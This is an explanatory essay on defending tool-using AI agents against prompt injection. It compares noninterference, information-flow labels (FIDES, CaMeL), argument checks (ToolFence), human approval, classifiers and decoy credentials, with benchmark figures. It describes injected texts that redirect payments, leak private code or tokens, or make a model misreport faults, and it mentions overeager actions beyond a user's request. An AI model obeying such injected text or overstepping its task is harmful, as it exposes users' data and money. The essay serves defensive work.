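Even a narrow token permits many requests. The ticket agent has to read files in the invoice repository and post replies, and an outsider can misuse both permissions by influencing the arguments (the values the model supplies in a tool call). The reply tool works the same way whether it posts an apology or a private source file.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a message from someone else tells the agent to use a different account. The tool and the amount are what the user wanted, so a check of the tool's name lets the payment through.

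Approving a tool in advance leaves the same gap. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of defences, treats such an approval as permission for one call, which an injected instruction can use before the user's own request does. In the paper's model of this attack, approving the exact call is secure and still lets the user's replies through.

A fixed rule, a person or a classifier (here, a model that judges whether an action is harmful) can decide whether a specific call may run. Text in a bug report cannot change a fixed rule, but somebody has to write the rule before knowing what the agent will need. A person can judge cases that nobody foresaw, but can review only a limited number each day. A classifier can judge every call, but will get some wrong.

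### What a rule should guarantee

The ideal is noninterference, which means that changing untrusted text must not change the agent's protected actions or outputs. If every action were protected, the ticket agent would be useless, because a report about invoices should lead it to different files than a report about passwords. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, therefore define noninterference with permitted leakage. Let *o* be a hostile report, *o*₀ a harmless one, and *L*(*o*) the information that the company allows the agent to use from a report, such as the product and the fault. The agent meets the definition if

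|P(violation given *o*) − P(violation given *o*₀)| ≤ ε whenever *L*(*o*) = *L*(*o*₀),

where a violation is a forbidden action or disclosure and ε is a small tolerance. If two reports describe the same invoice fault and one also asks for a private file, the agent should be almost equally unlikely to publish the file in both cases.

Nobody can test every possible report, so Alpay and Alpay looked for particular violations. In one set of tasks, a tool's output named an action that the policy forbade. In another, the context contained a secret from a different customer's record. A third set used documents with injected instructions, which hardly ever worked even without a defence. Including harmless versions of every task, the tests came to 576 runs across two models and six defences. Each figure below covers 16 attacks.

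| Defence | Model chose the forbidden action | Model disclosed the other customer's secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 (93.8%) | 3 (18.8%) |
| Markers around untrusted text | 11 (68.8%) | 9 (56.2%) |
| Removing what the policy forbids before the model reads it | 0 | 0 |

Marking the text as untrusted helped a little in one test and made results worse in the other. Removing the forbidden item worked every time, but this was nearly guaranteed because the test counted only exact matches with the text the defence had deleted. The models were also tiny, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and could easily be worse than current products at respecting markers. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a run without a violation does not prove noninterference. They also point out that blocking an action requires a second check after the model proposes it.

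### Labels on data

A rule can't determine from a sentence alone whether an outsider wrote it, but the harness can record this when the text arrives and keep the record attached as the agent uses the text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this with two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

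When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if anyone may read the bug report but only developers may read the invoice code, only developers may read a text based on both. A text based on trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

Before each tool call, the harness can then apply two rules:

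- **Integrity:** an action with consequences may run only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of tool nor its arguments.
- **Confidentiality:** data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The confidentiality rule doesn't stop an injected instruction from taking control of the agent, but it limits what the attacker can get. The integrity rule alone would still let the agent send out private data, but only when trusted instructions had led it to do so.

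Nobody can reliably work out which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined labels of everything the model has read. Once the ticket agent has read a single report from a stranger, all its later tool calls are untrusted, and the integrity rule would block every one that has consequences.

### Planning before reading

One way around this is to use two models, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls the dual LLM pattern. A planning model can call tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools. The system stores the second model's answers in named variables, and the planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents.

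CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines this pattern with labels. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels at each tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that these programs averaged 52 lines and about five tool calls on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. In a version adapted for agents that operate a computer through its screen, plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, because the planner had to provide for many more situations it had not yet seen.

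The ticket agent has no user typing requests, so the company's standing instructions would take the place of the request:

1. The planner reads the instructions and writes a program that fetches the report, finds the relevant code, drafts a reply and posts it.
2. The interpreter fetches the report and labels it as a customer's text that anyone may read.
3. The model without tools reads the report and returns the name of the product and a description of the fault. Both keep the customer's label.
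4. The interpreter looks up the product in the company's fixed list and reads the code from the matching repository. The code's label allows only developers to read it.
5. The model without tools drafts a reply from the report and the code. The draft gets both labels, so only developers may read it.
6. The program calls the reply tool. Anyone can read the bug tracker, so the interpreter refuses the call.

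Suppose the report contains a request for a private file. The model in step 5 may follow it and copy code into the draft, but the model can't post anything itself, and the confidentiality rule blocks the draft in step 6. But the same rule also blocks a legitimate explanation of the invoice fault, because that explanation is based on private code too. The company could have an engineer release the draft, or limit the model to a fixed set of replies.

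The labels also don't guarantee that the second model's answers are true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. A hostile report could likewise make the ticket agent record a serious fault as trivial, even though every tool call followed the rules.

### How FIDES differs

CaMeL's planner has to write the program before the report is read. FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the planner chooses its next step after each result. FIDES hides a value in a variable only if reading it would make the context less trusted. For example, the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

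If the planner needs information from a hidden text, it can ask the model that has no tools for a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES then records the type of the answer in its label. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so the company can let the planner read it and still act. The planner can also read the hidden text directly, but the integrity rule then blocks later actions with consequences. The FIDES tests did not include restricted answers, so the published results do not show how well this feature works.

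To protect secrets, FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a property deliberately weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public output, but not from revealing something through its choice of action. If the ticket agent posts one fixed reply when it finds damaged rows in the database and another when it finds none, customers learn whether there were any. Noninterference would prevent this by requiring that changing a secret never change anything visible to outsiders, but then an agent could hardly do anything in public after reading one private record.

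According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a programming language for agents, tracking gives a guarantee only for the data flows it covers, and it rarely covers them all. The paper gives CaMeL and FIDES as examples.

### Tasks solved with and without the defences

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

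| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero for the ordinary agent and from 21 to zero for FIDES. Hiding data in variables therefore adds no measured security once the checks are on, but it lets the agent do more work under the same rules. FIDES outperforms the ordinary agent with checks by 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was better at using the variables. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably lose less performance.

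There are two reasons for some caution about the count of zero successful attacks. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels could not miss an attack, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded these after inspection because they found that some of the attacks the benchmark counts as successful do not reach their goal, do only what the policy permits, or change only the wording of a text.

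CaMeL also reduces agents' performance. In tests by Li and colleagues with the model Qwen3-max, it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a subset of 200 runs, the average time rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had an interest in the outcome, but *AutoDojo* (2026) measured a larger drop in task completion with GPT-4o mini, from 66.7% to 26.3%. These tests used different models from the FIDES tests, so they don't establish which system reduces performance more.

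CaMeL also failed to stop some attacks outside AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that 12.3% of attacks through poisoned tool descriptions and 35.2% of attacks that unfold over a long task still worked. If the planner reads tool descriptions as trusted text, that would help explain the first result. FIDES explicitly assumes that the descriptions are trustworthy, so a company using either system has to review them before the planner sees them.

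### Checking the arguments

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, checks arguments without requiring a complete program in advance. A model first turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It sees only the request and tool definitions that the company has reviewed. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have and how often the agent may use it. For each argument, the permission also specifies one of three conditions:

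- the exact value, taken from the request or a trusted record;
- a source from which the value must come, such as a particular field in a particular file;
- no restriction, for arguments that don't matter to security.

An ordinary program then compares every call with the list. In the bill example, the recipient has to match the one in the file the user named, so a payment to the account in the stranger's message fails. If the agent needs a tool not on the list, a separate model reviews the request and can add a permission. The program then checks the call again.

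With ToolFence protecting Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, 2 percentage points fewer than without a defence. The average time rose by 63%. On another benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 45.4% to 5.1%. When Li and colleagues switched off only the argument checks, the rate rose to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed, from 44.3% to 45.0%. This is good evidence that checking tools alone misses many attacks and that checking arguments need not greatly reduce the number of tasks completed.

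The results of a further experiment, which seem to contradict this, reflect the mixture of attacks more than the value of each check. Li and colleagues collected proposed calls in AgentDojo's banking tasks and added the conditions one at a time. A check of the tool alone accepted 89.3% of the unauthorised calls. Also checking where the arguments came from reduced this only to 84.5%, then checking the stage of the task to 45.2%, and limiting the number of uses to 6.0%. Checking the source of an argument can't detect calls that come at the wrong stage or repeat an earlier payment, and the researchers had added many of these.

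All the unauthorised calls that passed every check came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. This user had been deceived before the agent started, like the employee who pasted a phishing prompt into Claude Code. Tracking where data came from cannot correct this, because the number did come from the user.

ToolFence did much worse on long tasks, where 29.4% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the reviewing model, which sometimes grants overly broad permissions.

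### Tasks that require obeying outside text

All these systems face the objection that useful work often requires an agent to follow instructions in somebody else's text. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that ignored every instruction from outside could not log in.

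Such tasks account for some of the losses in the FIDES tests. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, the integrity rule blocks the payment, as intended. The right sequence of tool calls depends on data the agent finds along the way in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks. How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the agent is used for.

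The objection covers both cases where outside text only supplies a value, such as the amount to pay on a bill, and cases where it determines what the agent should do. *ROPE* (2026), which tests another defence, sorts 57 AgentDojo tasks into 25 that the user specifies fully, 26 that leave a parameter open and 6 that leave the action open. A rule can handle an open parameter by naming the source that may fill it. In the login example, the rule could let the agent take the code from the latest email sent by that site and enter it only on that site. An instruction in the same email to forward the user's other messages would fail, because the user's request created no permission for it.

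Open actions are harder to control. The company can list the possible actions beforehand and have the agent choose one based on the outside text, but a user who says "do whatever my accountant's email asks" has given the accountant authority without setting a limit. A rule can restrict that authority to small payments and to emails from the accountant's real address. Beyond that, a person or a model has to judge whether each action is reasonable. ToolFence leaves this to its reviewing model, which is useful but isn't a fixed rule. Without the reviewer, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no defence.

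The ticket agent is mostly an easier case. A customer's steps for reproducing a fault may determine what the test does inside the sandbox, because the sandbox contains nothing worth protecting, but those steps don't give the customer any authority over the reply tool.

### Approval by a person

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts, but this rate doesn't show whether they approved harmful actions. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests and a user who clicked "allow" without reading would approve 100%, so both would have high approval rates. Users may also have refused some of the other 7% for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds.

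The figure does show how monotonous the job is. A user who approves 93 requests out of 100 has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Anthropic believes that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one. The study in which most paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through is better evidence that users miss dangers, because the researchers knew which command was harmful.

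Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from judging each step to stepping in when the work goes off course. That can be sensible for a developer who is watching the screen, but it doesn't stop a single harmful request that takes a second, and nobody is watching the ticket agent.

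Companies can make approval more reliable by asking for it less often, as Claude Code already does through sandboxing, and by showing the person the information they need to decide. Suppose an engineer has to approve each of the ticket agent's replies. At 100 reports a day and one minute per reply, this takes an hour and forty minutes a day. The engineer may not recognise three lines of private code in a fluent paragraph. Labels could help, because the harness can list the files the draft is based on beside the text. The approval should cover only that exact text, so that the agent can't change it afterwards.

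### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the model does more than the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. These rates are easier to interpret with numbers. Take an invented set of 10,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful commands | About 8 | About 2 |
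| 9,990 harmless commands | About 40 | About 9,950 |

Only about one blocked command in six is harmful, even though the classifier blocks very few of the harmless ones. With 100 harmful commands instead of 10, it would catch 83, miss 17 and still block about 40 harmless ones, so two thirds of the blocks would be justified. The usefulness of a block therefore depends on how common harmful commands are, which a company rarely knows. Anthropic gives both rates without sample sizes, so they may be less exact than they look.

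The 83% may not hold for injected instructions. An attacker, unlike an overeager model, is trying to get past the classifier, and can choose a harmful action that looks like a normal part of the task and try again after a failure. The classifier also judges actions against what the user asked for, which doesn't help if the user has pasted in the harmful request, as in the phishing exercise.

The rate could also be higher for injected instructions, because an action that a stranger requested may have nothing to do with the user's task. An overeager action is harder to recognise because it usually serves the task but goes too far. None of the 720 injection attempts that Anthropic commissioned against auto mode succeeded, but those tests covered the model and the classifier together, and the model may have resisted most attempts by itself.

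Li and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence, 7.0% when a model judged every call, and 5.1% with ToolFence. The two defences were similarly effective, but judging every call took 3.6 times as long as running without a defence, while ToolFence took 1.8 times as long. A classifier is thus a reasonable choice where nobody can write good rules, provided that something else limits the damage from the calls it misses. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

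### Detecting leaks with decoys

Some detectors look for credentials that are about to leak. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested three together. One examines the model's internal activity for signs that it is using a credential, before it writes anything. Another searches the output for decoys, false credentials that the company has planted in the context. The third adds up, over a conversation, how much each reply seems to reveal.

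| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% |
| Decoys alone | 30% | 0% |
| Internal activity alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three detectors | 94% | 1.8% |

A decoy gives no false alarms because the agent has no legitimate reason to repeat it. It also misses every attack that does not touch it. If the context holds *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of detection is

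*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the detector overlooks a decoy in the output. With four real credentials, twelve decoys and a β of 1%, this gives about 74%. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell them apart. If a note in the context identifies the real database password, the decoys beside it are useless.

Decoys work better with a credential broker. The broker keeps the real credentials out of the context, so *m* is zero and any credential the attacker picks is a decoy. The chance of detection rises to 99%, and the attacker gets no working credentials. However, decoys do not reveal the theft of a source file unless the agent also happens to repeat a decoy.

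The combined system would raise about 180 false alarms in 10,000 harmless tasks, which is probably too many for an engineer to investigate but acceptable if the harness simply withholds the reply. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. They tested the first detector on models of up to 8 billion parameters whose internal activity anyone can examine. Most commercial providers don't give customers that access. The third detector caught 90% of leaks spread over a conversation, but they tested it on only 50 invented conversations.

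For agents, the most serious gap is that the system checks the model's text but not the arguments of its tool calls. If a hostile report led the ticket agent to put its repository token into the URL of a web request, the text detectors would miss the token. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same checks to arguments before a call runs. The harness is a good place for these checks because every call passes through it.

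### Choosing a decider for each action

The ticket agent's company doesn't have to use one method for everything.

| Action | Who or what decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Fixed rule | The file is in the repository listed for the product on the report form |
| Querying the database | Fixed rule | The query is one of a few prepared ones and can only read |
| Running a test | Fixed rule | The test runs in the sandbox with no network connection |
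| Posting a fixed reply | Fixed rule | The reply goes to the current report, once |
| Posting any other text | An engineer | The engineer has seen the exact text and the files behind it |
| Anything else | Fixed rule | Always refused |

A classifier could still scan the drafts before the engineer reads them and move suspicious ones to the top of the queue. A false alarm would then take an extra minute of the engineer's time instead of leaving a customer without an answer. The engineer would have to read the other drafts just as carefully, since the classifier will have missed some suspicious ones.

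This arrangement is possible because the ticket agent repeats the same few tasks. A developer who asks a coding agent to investigate an unfamiliar fault can't list the commands in advance, and would soon tire of approving them one by one. A classifier inside a sandbox is more practical for that work. The developer should then choose the sandbox's files and network rules assuming the classifier will miss roughly one overeager action in six.
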